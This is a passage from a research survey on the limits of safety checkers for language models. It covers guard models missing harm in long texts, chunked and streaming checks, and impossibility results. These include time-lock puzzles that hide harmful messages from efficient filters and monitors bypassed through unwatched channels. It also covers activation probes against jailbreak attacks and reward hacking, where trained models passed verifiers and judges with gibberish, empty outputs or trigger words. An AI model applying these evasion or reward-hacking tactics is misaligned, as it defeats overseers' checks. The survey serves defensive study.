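These changes could have happened together without one causing the other, so the researchers also intervened directly. The six guards flagged 47.8% of unsafe texts of 8,192 words or more. Hiding the filler from the guards' attention raised this to 70.2%, while hiding the unsafe sample and leaving an equal amount of filler visible lowered it to 24.0%. The improvement therefore came from keeping the unsafe sample visible, not just from having less to read. The guards also seem to flag some unsafe texts for reasons unrelated to the unsafe sample, since they still flagged 24.0% when it was hidden.

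Increasing attention to the sample had a smaller effect. Multiplying it by eight in the 5% of attention components most selective for the sample raised unsafe recall by 6.4 points, while the same change to randomly chosen components did not help. This supports the explanation, but the selective components account for only a small part of the loss.

### Checking a text in chunks

One remedy is to split the text into chunks, check each one and reject the whole text if the guard flags any of them. A 100-word sample makes up 0.3% of a 32,768-word text but about 20% of a 512-word chunk. Chen and colleagues found that splitting the longest texts into 256-word chunks raised the six guards' average F1 score on them from 40.2 to 78.1.

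The full method chooses a chunk size based on the text's length and whether it is a prompt or a response. It also checks the whole text first and keeps any "unsafe" verdict. Over five test sets, this raised the six guards' average score by 21.8 points. The gain was 40.0 points for one guard and zero for PolyGuard, which was already among the most robust on long text. On the longest texts, the method processed 2.9 times as many tokens as a single check.

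Chunking also gives a guard more chances to reject a safe text. If the guard wrongly flags a share f of safe chunks and its errors are independent, the false-reject rate for a text of k chunks is:

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

A 32,000-word text has 63 chunks of up to 512 words. If the guard wrongly flags 1% of safe chunks (f = 1%), it passes all 63 chunks of a safe text with probability 0.99⁶³, or about 53%, so it wrongly rejects about 47% of safe texts of that length. The 5,000-word thriller has 10 chunks, and the guard would wrongly reject about 10% of safe thrillers of that length. To wrongly reject only 1% of safe 32,000-word texts, the guard could wrongly flag only about one safe chunk in 6,300.

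In practice, a guard's errors are partly correlated. A guard that wrongly flags one scene of a crime novel is likely to flag others in the same book, which concentrates the errors in fewer texts. If the errors always fell on the same texts, the guard would wrongly reject only 1% of all texts.

Chen and colleagues measured how the false-reject rate rises in practice. For 256-word texts that fit in one chunk, the six guards' average rate was 14.2%. For texts of 32,768 words it was much higher, especially with small chunks:

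| Words per chunk | Number of chunks | False-reject rate |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 64 | 34.9% |
| 256 | 128 | 45.4% |
| 128 | 256 | 57.7% |
| 64 | 512 | 75.5% |

Choosing the chunk size according to the text's length avoids the highest of these false-reject rates. On texts not used for tuning, the full method still raised the average false-reject rate across lengths from 16.9% to 29.4%. Another method, which sharpens the guard's attention instead of dividing the text, needs less computation and raised the rate only to 21.9%. But its average gain in score was smaller, at 12.6 points, and it requires access to the guard's internals.

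Ordinary text, such as a novel or a long medical answer, could produce more false rejects than these tests did, because the filler in the tests had been screened beforehand. The researchers ran the Wikipedia passages through several of the guards they were testing and removed every passage that any of them flagged. If the errors were independent, the rise from 14.2% to 34.9% with 512-word chunks implies that each extra chunk of filler caused a false alarm only about 0.4% of the time.

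False alarms can also make chunking look better at finding harm than it is. Suppose a guard misses the only unsafe passage in a 63-chunk text. If it wrongly flags 1% of safe chunks, it still has a 46% chance of rejecting the text by flagging at least one of the other 62. A benchmark that records only the final verdict would count that rejection as a success, so testers should also record which chunks the guard flagged.

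Chen and colleagues repeated their tests with three other kinds of filler, using 800 samples and the same six guards. Between the shortest and longest texts, unsafe recall fell by 41.3 points in filler from real chatbot conversations, 34.7 in computer code and 33.0 in Chinese Wikipedia. Chunking raised the average F1 score by 24.0, 12.1 and 16.7 points respectively. Dilution therefore also occurs in filler other than English Wikipedia. However, the researchers report no false-reject rates for these fillers, so it is unknown how often chunking makes guards reject safe text of a more ordinary kind.

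### Harm that no single chunk contains

Suppose the thriller names the ingredients of a poison in its first chapter, the amounts in its second and the steps in its third. The content policy allows each of these alone but disallows the complete procedure. Even a chunk checker that judged every chunk correctly could accept the thriller, because no single chunk contains the complete procedure.

*LongGuard* does not measure this kind of failure, since each of its unsafe samples is complete in itself. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) similarly objects that checking long texts one sentence at a time "overlooks how harmful content interacts with its surrounding text". *AprielGuard* (2025), which presents a guard model and a long-text benchmark, lists malicious content "embedded across multiple references" among the cases a capable guard must detect.

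Overlapping chunks help when a boundary separates two neighbouring sentences, but not when the related passages are chapters apart. A checker could examine every pair of chunks together, but 63 chunks form 1,953 pairs. With a 1% false-reject rate per pair and independent errors, it would reject almost every safe text. The thriller's procedure has three parts, so the checker would have to examine groups of three, and 63 chunks form 39,711 of those.

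Splitting a text can also make harmless content look harmful. A chapter of racist speech may be acceptable under a policy that allows depictions of racism in fiction, but a chunk from the middle of the speech may not show that it belongs to a story. If so, a guard that sees only that chunk would be right to flag it, even though the whole text is safe.

Checking the whole text avoids both problems in principle. The full chunking method in *LongGuard* includes such a check, but that same check missed most of the complete unsafe samples in the longest texts. There is no reason to expect it to do better when the guard also has to connect several distant passages. A user can also collect the parts from separate replies, in which case no single output contains the whole procedure.

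### Checking while the model is still writing

Chat products usually display a reply as the model writes it, so a check of the finished text may come after the user has read the harmful part. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard, Qwen3Guard-Stream, that labels each token safe, controversial or unsafe as it arrives, based on the text so far. The developers flag a reply only when two consecutive tokens are labelled unsafe or controversial, so that one stray label doesn't stop it.

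Qwen3Guard-Stream processes each token once. A guard that reread the accumulated text after every 32 tokens would process about 643,000 tokens to check a 6,400-token reply, roughly 100 times the reply's length. Processing each token only once loses some accuracy. The largest streaming version averaged an F1 score of 81.1 on English responses, compared with 83.9 for the version that reads complete replies.

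The Qwen Team also tested how quickly the guard flags unsafe or controversial content. People marked the first such sentence in 813 replies, and the guard's first flag fell within that sentence in 86.0% of cases. On 569 outputs that also included the model's reasoning, the guard detected the unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in 66.8% of cases.

In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) retested the largest version on the same 813 replies, using its strict setting. It flagged 89.9% of them by the end of the marked sentence and 2.2% later, and missed the other 7.9%. The marked sentence was the first one in 91% of the replies, so these results provide little evidence about harm late in a long text. When Chen and colleagues tested the same guard at the same setting, its unsafe recall fell from 84.6% at 256 words to 18.4% at 32,768, so checking every token evidently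 does not protect a guard from dilution.

False rejects also accumulate over repeated checks, as they do with chunks. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a test set called StreamSafe and applied several guards after each sentence of a reply. Qwen3Guard-Gen, the version designed for complete replies, had an F1 score of 95.3 when it read each reply once. When it checked after every sentence, it flagged 45.4% of the safe replies at least once, compared with 12.6% for Qwen3Guard-Stream.

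The guard that Yu and colleagues trained on partial replies wrongly flagged an average of 7.4% of safe replies across five test sets. One of those sets, StreamSafe, was built in the same way as the guard's training data, so the guard may do better on it than on other text. In their timing tests, the average reply was only about 160 tokens long and was divided into 16 pieces. A 5,000-word story would give the guard many more chances to make a mistake.

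Their system holds back each piece of text until the guard has checked it, while the model writes the next piece. At ordinary writing speeds, this added 36 milliseconds to a whole reply, compared with 576 if the model had to stop and wait after each piece. Delay is therefore a smaller obstacle to frequent checks than false rejects are.

Kavumba and colleagues tried to stop harmful replies earlier by predicting what would come next. They had four models continue each partial reply several times, scored the continuations with another guard, and trained their own guard to predict the average score. The largest version flagged 92.6% of the 813 unsafe replies in time and missed 4.9%. But it estimates what a model is likely to write next, rather than whether the existing text breaks the policy, so it could stop a thriller just before a dangerous-looking scene that would have turned out to be harmless.

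A streaming check cannot take back text that the user has already seen. If a thriller gives the ingredients for a disallowed procedure in its first chapter and the steps in its third, the check can block only the steps, and to do that it has to connect them with a passage thousands of words earlier.

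## What no checker of outputs can guarantee

The error rates reported so far are for particular guard models and judges, and better ones might avoid many of those errors. Three mathematical results describe errors that no improvement to a checker can remove. Real systems only partly meet their assumptions, so these results are weaker in practice.

### Decidable and undecidable rules

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, ask when an exact checker can exist, meaning one with no false accepts or false rejects. They treat a content policy as a set of forbidden strings (finite sequences of characters). The set is decidable if a single program always stops and correctly reports whether any given string is in the set, however much time and memory it needs.

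For a model that can emit every finite string, an exact checker exists if and only if the set of forbidden strings is decidable.

Half of the proof is immediate, because a program that decides the set can itself serve as the checker. For the other half, suppose that somebody already has an exact checker. It takes a prompt and an output, so using it to decide whether a string is forbidden requires three steps:

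1. Try every combination of prompt and random seed in a fixed order until the model outputs the string. The search always ends, because the model can emit every string.
2. Give the checker that prompt and the string.
3. Return the checker's verdict, which is correct because the checker is exact.

Together these steps form a program that always stops with the right answer, so the set is decidable.

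If the set is undecidable, every checker gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many strings. If a checker were wrong on only 1,000 strings, adding a list of those strings with the correct verdicts would produce a program that decides the set, which is impossible. This holds even if nobody knows which strings belong on the list, because the program would still exist. A checker with no false accepts must therefore reject infinitely many permitted strings, and one with no false rejects must pass infinitely many forbidden ones. Randomness doesn't help, since a checker that tosses coins still has at least a 50% chance of error on some output.

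A rule that bans a list of phrases is decidable, because a program can read the text once, character by character, and track how much of each phrase it has matched. It can also take some context into account, for example by banning a word unless a certain other word immediately follows.

### Predicting what a program will do

Rules about the behaviour of programs are harder to check. Suppose a rule forbids any program that deletes the user's files, and a model writes a program that checks whether each even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes, and deletes the files if it finds one that isn't. The program is harmless only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so a checker that was always right about such programs would settle the conjecture.

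The general proof uses the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. If one could, a programmer could write a second program that applies the test to its own text and then does the opposite of what the test predicts. For any program, we can build a new one that simulates it without touching the files, then deletes them if the simulation stops. The new program deletes the files exactly when the original stops, so an exact checker for file deletion would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

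Rice's theorem (1953) extends the argument to every property of a program's results that some programs have and others lack. Amer and colleagues restate it for actions, because a program can delete files without ever returning a result. Their version covers any rule that depends only on a program's actions and forbids some programs but not others. Running a program can reveal a harmful action, but it cannot confirm that a program that never stops is safe.

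Checking the checkers is difficult for the same reason. Amer and colleagues prove that no single procedure can tell, from the code of every possible checker, whether that checker ever makes a false accept. This holds for every rule that infinitely many strings break, including a ban on a single word. People can still prove that particular checkers make no false accepts, and the proof is trivial for a checker that rejects everything.

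### Why infinitely many errors may not matter

Real products limit the length of their outputs, so the number of possible outputs is finite. The forbidden ones therefore form a finite set, which is always decidable because a program could, in principle, store the complete list. This means the theorem doesn't rule out an exact checker for the 5,000-word thriller. Nobody could compile the list in practice, since even a vocabulary of 20,000 words allows more than 10^21,000 texts of that length. A much shorter program might give the same verdicts, but the theorem doesn't show whether one exists.

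The theorem also covers the number of errors but not their frequency. For any given model, some finite set of strings accounts for more than 99% of what it writes. A checker that passed only the permitted strings in that set would make no false accepts and would wrongly reject less than 1% of outputs. Amer and colleagues show that such a checker exists for every policy and every error rate above zero, although no single method can construct one in every case when the policy is undecidable. The high error rates of guard models on long texts must therefore have other causes, such as the dilution that Chen and colleagues measured.

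A low average error rate in ordinary use is less reassuring when an attacker is looking for exceptions, because the attacker needs only a few forbidden outputs that the checker passes. For undecidable policies, Amer and colleagues therefore recommend stating a tolerated error rate together with the assumed kind of use and attacker.

It is also unclear whether ordinary content policies are undecidable. The theorem assumes a definite set of forbidden strings, but a rule against "actionable instructions" does not define one until someone specifies which reader must be able to act on them. Amer and colleagues prove undecidability for an idealised reader who can carry out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They caution that this is not a theorem about persuading people.

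### Harm that depends on the recipient

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) applied Rice's theorem to models that write programs. They distinguished semantic rules, which concern what a text means or does, from syntactic rules, which concern the characters it contains. They concluded that no checker can reliably enforce a semantic rule on every program, but acknowledged that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers because their memory is limited.

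Their second result does apply to outputs of limited length. Suppose a policy forbids a text and also every encoded version of it that the recipient can decode. The checker sees only the output and doesn't know which codes the recipient knows. For any permitted text, some code turns a forbidden text into it. If the recipient might know that code, the policy must forbid the permitted text too. The same argument applies to every other permitted text, so the only consistent policies are to permit everything or to permit nothing.

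The argument by Glukhov and colleagues is compatible with exact checkers for outputs of limited length. In their argument, whether a string is forbidden depends on what the recipient knows, whereas Amer and colleagues use a fixed set of forbidden strings. A policy that covered only what an ordinary reader would understand could avoid the all-or-nothing result, but it would permit messages in private codes.

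The argument also assumes that the model can apply whatever code the user specifies. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, provide some evidence of how much accuracy the model loses when it does this. They tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult multiple-choice science questions under two attacks that break up the request and disguise the answer. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. Disguised answers can therefore be much less reliable, but the difference between the two attacks suggests that others might reduce accuracy less.

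Harm can also come from combining separate outputs. If a user collects individually permitted parts of a disallowed procedure in three conversations, an exact checker of single outputs would correctly pass all three replies. Glukhov and colleagues note that the user must already know which parts to ask for and how they fit together. Smaller parts make each reply look more innocent but require the user to know more beforehand. If each reply gave only one letter, the user would need to know the disallowed text already to put the letters in order.

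A provider could look for related requests across a user's conversations, but the user can get some of the information from other models or books. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating this as a computer security problem, with measures such as monitoring users and limiting what untrusted users and inputs can access.

### Harm that no fast checker can recognise

Even when an exact checker exists, it may be too slow to use. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that some models can produce harmful outputs that no efficient checker can distinguish from harmless ones. This holds even if the checker runs for longer than the model, as long as it doesn't have enough time to break the cryptography that hides the harm. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) restates the theorem in a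 more general framework and limits the checker's running time for the same reason.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles are secure. A time-lock puzzle hides a message in a way that is quick to lock but slow to open, even with many computers. Ball and colleagues use a version that Rivest and colleagues proposed in 1996. Whoever makes the puzzle multiplies two prime numbers to get n. The solver starts with another number and squares it repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after dividing by n each time.

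For example, if the primes are 7 and 11, n is 77. Starting with 2, ten squarings modulo 77 give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The solver has to do them in order, because each squaring needs the previous result. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and someone who knows the two primes can shrink that exponent. The remainder when 1,024 is divided by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 is 4, and 2⁴ is 16. The results soon repeat in this small example, but real puzzles use very large primes and far more squarings. The final number is the key to the hidden message.

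Ball and colleagues also use a harmfulness oracle, a function that scores harmless outputs zero and harmful outputs above zero. The oracle represents an output's effects in the world. Neither the model nor the checker can consult it while running, though both may have seen examples of harmful and harmless outputs during training. One example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude certain clients. The plan may look reasonable, and its harm may become clear only when someone carries it out.

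The proof has three steps:

1. Take a model that writes harmless text by making random choices among possible next words.
2. Build a second model that makes the same kinds of choices but takes its random bits from a locked harmful message. The locked message looks random to anyone who can't open it, so the two models' texts look alike.
3. Define the oracle so that it recovers the bits from the text, opens the puzzle and scores the text by the message inside.

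An efficient checker must flag the two models' outputs at almost the same rate, since otherwise it could tell them apart. If it flags 5% of each, its false-accept rate is 95% and its false-reject rate is 5%, giving a Youden index of 0. Making it stricter or more lenient would leave the index close to 0.

This construction is contrived, as Ball and colleagues acknowledge for their related results on filtering prompts. A thriller from the second model would read like any other thriller. Under the formal theorem's settings, opening the hidden message would take too long for any reader to use it. Using fewer squarings would make the message easier to open, but the proof would then rule out only checkers with less computing time. Under a content policy based on what a text tells its reader, this thriller would be safe. The theorem therefore matters more for policies based on an output's eventual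 consequences.

The puzzle's security is also an assumption. Researchers have not proved that repeated squaring has no general shortcut, and a sufficiently powerful quantum computer would break this version. Other time-lock puzzles depend on assumptions that may hold against quantum computers, but Ball and colleagues leave open whether their proof technique works with any such puzzle.

Weaknesses that seem artificial have led to real attacks before. In 2016, someone stole more than $60 million by exploiting a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that had once seemed purely theoretical. This is a good reason to look for hidden messages in models' outputs, but it is not evidence that existing models produce them.

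### Rules that a program can enforce exactly

A search for fixed strings is exact, however long the text is, but it detects only those strings. That is why the string search Zhou and colleagues tried missed most unsafe responses.

A checker can determine exactly what a program will do if the program's running time has a known limit. If the Goldbach program could test only the first million even numbers, a checker could run it in an isolated environment and see whether it tried to delete anything. Each run covers only one input, as with a unit test. Requiring programs to follow a particular format doesn't help unless the format also limits what they can compute.

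A monitor can enforce some rules without predicting anything. It watches a program run and can stop it before each action. With the original Goldbach program, the monitor simply waits and blocks the deletion if the program attempts it. Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor is exact if three conditions hold:

- The developer can name every harmful action.
- The monitor sees every action.
- The monitor can stop each action before it happens.

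A monitor can enforce its written rule exactly and still allow damage if the rule omits the action that causes it. For example, a program forbidden to delete files might overwrite them with blanks. A program might also act through a channel that the monitor doesn't watch.

Monitors are most useful for AI agents, because the harm an agent could do often involves actions developers can name, such as making a payment or changing a password. They don't solve the problem of the thriller, where the action is showing text to the user whether the story is safe or unsafe. The monitor would have to judge the text itself. Amer and colleagues prove that if the set of forbidden texts is undecidable, no monitor can control their delivery exactly.

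### Checks that read the model's activations

The theorems in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, by Ball and colleagues, support the claim that no efficient external filter can work for every possible model. They do not show that external filters fail for every model, or that access to a model's internals (its architecture and weights) is enough to ensure safety. The paper goes further than its theorems in concluding that "safety cannot be achieved by designing filters external to the LLM internals", and it kept this conclusion when it appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

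Access to a model's internals would remove one obstacle in the output-filter proof. The second model has the harmful message before locking it, so someone who understood the model's computation might find the message there. Access would not remove the limit that Amer and colleagues prove. Anyone with the weights can recompute the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes each token) from the prompt and output, so a checker that uses activations is still a program that judges a prompt and an output.

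Reading activations may still help in practice. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) points out that external filters must decide quickly, while the model can reason for much longer. A check on the activations can use the results of that reasoning without repeating it.

Cunningham and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tested this with a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads a model's activations. At each token, the probe computes:

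probability of harm = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations from all the model's layers, w is a list of learned weights and b is a learned constant. The function σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1.

Training the probe is difficult because each label covers a whole exchange (a prompt and its reply). If two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one later becomes harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 0.5 probability of harm throughout that paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave more weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm, which lets it treat the opening as harmless. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one unusual token would not trigger a false alarm. The probe performed worst when they left out both changes.

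The researchers compared the probe with two external classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get information related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set all the classifiers to refuse 0.1% of a collection of real chatbot conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the probe. It did better than the smaller external classifier and almost as well as the larger one, but flagged more harmless scientific requests. The researchers estimate that, for a typical open model, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small external classifier.

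Combining the probe with the larger external classifier worked better than using either alone or combining the two external classifiers. The probe's scores were less closely correlated with the larger classifier's scores than the smaller classifier's were. This suggests that reading activations can reduce the shared errors that limit panels of judges. However, the researchers chose the weights for each combination using the same data on which they tested it. For the probe and the larger classifier, equal weights worked nearly as well.

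The researchers then built a complete system around the probe. The probe reads every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to an external classifier, and the final score combines the probe's result with the classifier's. The table compares this system with three earlier ones. In the oldest, from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), one classifier reads the prompt and another reads the reply.

| System | High-risk attacks found | Attacks per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
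|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading prompt and reply together | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then an external classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

An attack counts as high-risk if it produces answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's on more than five of eight target questions. Language models graded the detail, so the results depend partly on another imperfect judge.

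Reading the prompt and reply together roughly halved the rate of successful attacks. This fits the argument by Glukhov and colleagues that a checker may not be able to tell from the output alone what it means to the recipient. The system with the probe had the lowest rate, but one successful attack is too few to establish an improvement. If the attempts were independent, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per 1,000, a range that includes the other three rates.

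The system rarely interrupts harmless use, according to the refusal figures. If almost all ordinary traffic is harmless, the false-reject rate there can't be much above 0.05%. The table gives no false-accept rate for ordinary traffic, and a failed search for attacks doesn't prove none exist. No participant in the paid testing programme found an attack on the system with two external classifiers that drew answers to all eight questions in nearly as much detail as an unprotected model gives. Experts outside the programme later used automated tools and substantial effort to find attacks that worked across the target questions.

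These results support using activations but do not show that external filters are bound to fail. The larger external classifier did slightly better than the probe on its own and remains part of the final system. The tests also covered a narrow group of subjects. The proof by Ball and colleagues requires a model built to hide messages, and the tests did not use one. The system judges each exchange separately, so it could miss a procedure that a user assembles from several conversations.

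## What happens when a model is trained or selected against a checker

Most of the error rates in the earlier sections come from tests on fixed sets of outputs. In practice, a system often uses a checker's verdicts to choose which outputs to keep or to train the model that writes them. Both uses change the mix of outputs that get through, so a checker can do much worse than its measured error rates suggest.

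### Trying again until a reply passes

Suppose that 10% of a model's replies are unsafe, and that a checker passes 25% of the unsafe replies and rejects 5% of the safe ones. Of 1,000 replies, 100 are unsafe and 25 of those pass. The other 900 are safe and 855 of those pass. The checker therefore accepts 880 replies, of which 25, or 2.8%, are unsafe. In general:

unsafe share of accepted replies = u × A ÷ (u × A + (1 − u) × (1 − R))

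Here u is the share of all replies that are unsafe, A is the false-accept rate and R is the false-reject rate.

After a rejection, the system could ask the model for another reply, and repeat this until one passes. That does not lower the 2.8%, because each attempt is a fresh draw with the same odds. A reply accepted on the fiftieth attempt is as likely to be unsafe as one accepted on the first. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the corresponding formula for n attempts at a task:

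chance of ending with a good output = (a ÷ s) × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

The chance that a single attempt is both good and accepted is a, and the chance that the checker accepts it is s. In the example, a is 0.855 and s is 0.88, so one attempt produces an accepted safe reply 85.5% of the time and two attempts do so 95.8% of the time. More attempts cannot raise this above a/s, or 97.2%, because they only reduce the number of requests that end without a reply.

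This calculation assumes that every request is equally likely to draw an unsafe reply. Suppose instead that 100 of 1,000 requests always draw one and the other 900 never do. The checker still accepts 855 safe and 25 unsafe replies on the first attempt. But the second attempt covers only the 120 requests whose first replies were rejected, and 75 of those always draw unsafe replies. About 30% of the replies accepted on the second attempt are therefore unsafe. If the system keeps trying and the checker's errors are independent, every request eventually gets an accepted reply, and 10% of those replies are unsafe, the same as with no checker.

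Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found a similar effect in programming. They drew 200 programs for each problem in HumanEval and kept the first one that passed the tests. Problems that needed more attempts tended to be harder, and their accepted programs were more often wrong. With a penalty for each wrong program that passed, the best number of attempts was often below 10 even if computing was free, and for some weak models it was zero. A safety filter that resamples should probably also stop after a few rejections and refuse, although the experiment did not cover safety.

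Asking the judge several times about each reply and taking the majority verdict does not always help either. Suppose there are 40% of unsafe replies that the judge wrongly accepts 60% of the time, and it almost always catches the rest. A single verdict then passes about 25% of unsafe replies, but a majority of many verdicts passes nearly all of the 40%. Even if the votes also removed every false reject, the unsafe share of accepted replies would rise from 2.8% to about 4.3%. Iyengar proves that, with unlimited attempts, extra votes make accepted outputs less reliable exactly when they increase false accepts by a larger factor than correct accepts. Real judges met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

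Some systems instead generate several replies and keep the one with the highest score, which makes the checker's rare mistakes matter more. If one reply in 1,000 is unsafe but gets a perfect safety score, and no other reply does, choosing the best of 10 replies selects an unsafe one about 1% of the time, rising to about 63% with 1,000 replies.

### Searching for a flagged reply

Researchers who test a model's safety often do the opposite, sampling many replies and keeping the ones that a checker flags. With the same checker and the same 1,000 replies, they would keep 75 unsafe replies and 45 safe ones, so 37.5% of the collection would be false alarms. This share grows as the model gets safer. If safety training reduced the unsafe share of replies from 10% to 1%, false alarms would make up about 87% of the collection.

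A search that stops at the first flagged reply can appear to succeed against a model that is never unsafe. If the checker wrongly flags 5% of safe replies and its errors are independent, 100 attempts produce at least one flag 99.4% of the time. An attack success rate based on many attempts therefore needs a second check of the flagged replies, preferably by people.

The second check can fail too. If the judge flags the deceptive, harmful-sounding answers described by Panfilov and colleagues (2025), a search will collect them, and people without the relevant expertise might confirm the judge's verdict. The result could greatly overstate how much usable help an attacker gets. This overstatement is an inference from how selection works, but it follows whenever a judge flags deceptive replies more often than honest refusals.

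### Why random errors mostly slow learning

In training, the checker's verdict determines which outputs become more likely. The method used for DeepSeek-R1 samples several replies to one prompt and compares each reply's reward with the group's average. With the example checker, safe replies earn an average reward of 0.95 and unsafe ones earn 0.25. The difference, 0.70, is the checker's Youden index, J, which would be 1 for a perfect checker.

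The method then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, so the learning signal derived by Rad and colleagues is:

average advantage of good outputs − average advantage of bad outputs = J ÷ σ

An output's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by σ. The share of bad outputs shrinks if J is above 0, drifts without direction if J is 0, and grows if J is below 0. In this analysis, random errors delay learning but do not change the final result, provided J stays positive and training continues long enough.

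The delay can be long when unsafe replies are rare. Under the formula, the example checker gives about 65% of a perfect checker's signal when 10% of replies are unsafe, but only about 30% when 1% are. At 1%, most of the replies it rejects are safe, and these mistakes add variation to the rewards without helping the model learn.

Experiments broadly support the theory. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, leaving J at 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when trained without reversed rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers reversed the rewards for 30%, even though J was 0.4.

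The kind of error also matters when training is limited. In code-generation experiments by Rad and colleagues, models trained with J fixed at 0.3 scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejects and 14.6 when most were false accepts, compared with 20.8 when there were no errors. Gupta and Joshi add that random errors can lower the final result when developers take the common precaution of penalising the model for moving far from its starting point.

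### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

A random error is equally likely on any two outputs with the same ground truth. A systematic error depends on a property of the output, such as its format or a particular word, so the model can learn to produce or avoid that property. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) inserted both kinds of error into an exact checker. Their models had to solve sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so the researchers always knew the right verdict.

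| Inserted error | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Random false accepts or false rejects | Mostly a delay |
| Rejecting correct answers in a common format | Delay |
| Accepting wrong answers close to the right one | Plateau |
| Accepting any answer containing "Certainly" | Plateau |
| Accepting any answer containing "python" | Collapse |

According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy reached 85.6% with the exact checker, 64.3% when using the word "Certainly" guaranteed a reward and 0.6% when using "python" did. With "Certainly", a model put the word at the start and mostly still did the arithmetic correctly. With "python", it wrote code that it couldn't run and made up the output, giving −33.054 instead of 79.637 for the sum above.

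Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the pattern appears before training and whether it tends to accompany correct answers. They repeated the experiment with many short token sequences as the pattern. Common patterns led to collapse when they accompanied wrong answers and to a plateau when they accompanied correct ones. Rare patterns that accompanied wrong answers tended to disappear, because the rewards for correct answers did not reinforce them.

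Training plateaus because the reward stops distinguishing good outputs from bad ones. When the checker accepted answers close to the right one, its false-accept rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned the same reward, so J was close to 0 and the model had nothing more to learn from. J measured before training therefore doesn't predict the result, because it changes as training changes the outputs.

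A checker that makes fewer errors at the start of training can even produce a less accurate model. The researchers halved the range of wrong answers that the checker accepted by allowing only those above the right answer or only those below it. This checker initially made fewer errors than the one that accepted both, but the models trained against it ended up less accurate, probably because the one-sided reward taught them to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

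Systematic false rejects were less harmful because the models learned to avoid them. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that caused errors in the language detector. Both models could then improve at arithmetic, after a delay.

### Verifiers and judges that models have exploited

Models in training also find weaknesses in a checker that nobody planted. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to verify mathematical answers, writing out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Fine-tuning raised its recall on answers that a rule-based checker had rejected from 0.49 to 0.62, and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73. They then used it with the rule-based checker to train Qwen2.5-7B, and had GPT-4o independently check samples of Qwen's answers.

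After about 450 iterations, the training reward rose sharply and diverged from the reward based on GPT-4o's verdicts, which later dropped steeply. Qwen2.5-7B had learned to pass the verifier with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long gibberish. A discriminative verifier, which gave its verdict without writing reasoning, did not have this problem. In a separate run, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of those based on GPT-4o's verdicts.

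Huang and colleagues suggest that a verifier that writes out its reasoning gives the model being trained more to manipulate. In their tests, a third verifier, also generative, was as precise as the discriminative one and had higher recall, 0.86 against 0.78. But adversarial openings, such as a claim that the answer is known to be correct, made it accept wrong answers 22.1% of the time, against 0.2% for the discriminative verifier. High accuracy on ordinary outputs is therefore poor evidence that a verifier will withstand training. A training run in which the model doesn't exploit the verifier is also weak evidence, because the model may not have been strong enough to find the weakness.

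Gupta and Joshi report similar failures with LLM judges. In one study, 5 of 10 training runs on MATH collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly onto empty outputs, which the judge accepted as correct. In another, 94% of outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which the judge also accepted. Using a judge that reasons before deciding did not reliably solve the problem. In one experiment, a model trained against such a judge also fooled the stronger judge that the researchers used for evaluation, so their evaluation could not reveal the exploitation.

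### How rubric scores drift from quality

Rubrics make exploitation less obvious because the outputs remain readable. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions. Rewards came from a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, in some runs and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, in others. Every 25 iterations, the researchers had three leading models check the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. They counted a mark as wrong only if all three models rejected it.

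| Subject and training judge | Share of new marks that were wrong |
|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak judge | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong judge | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend |
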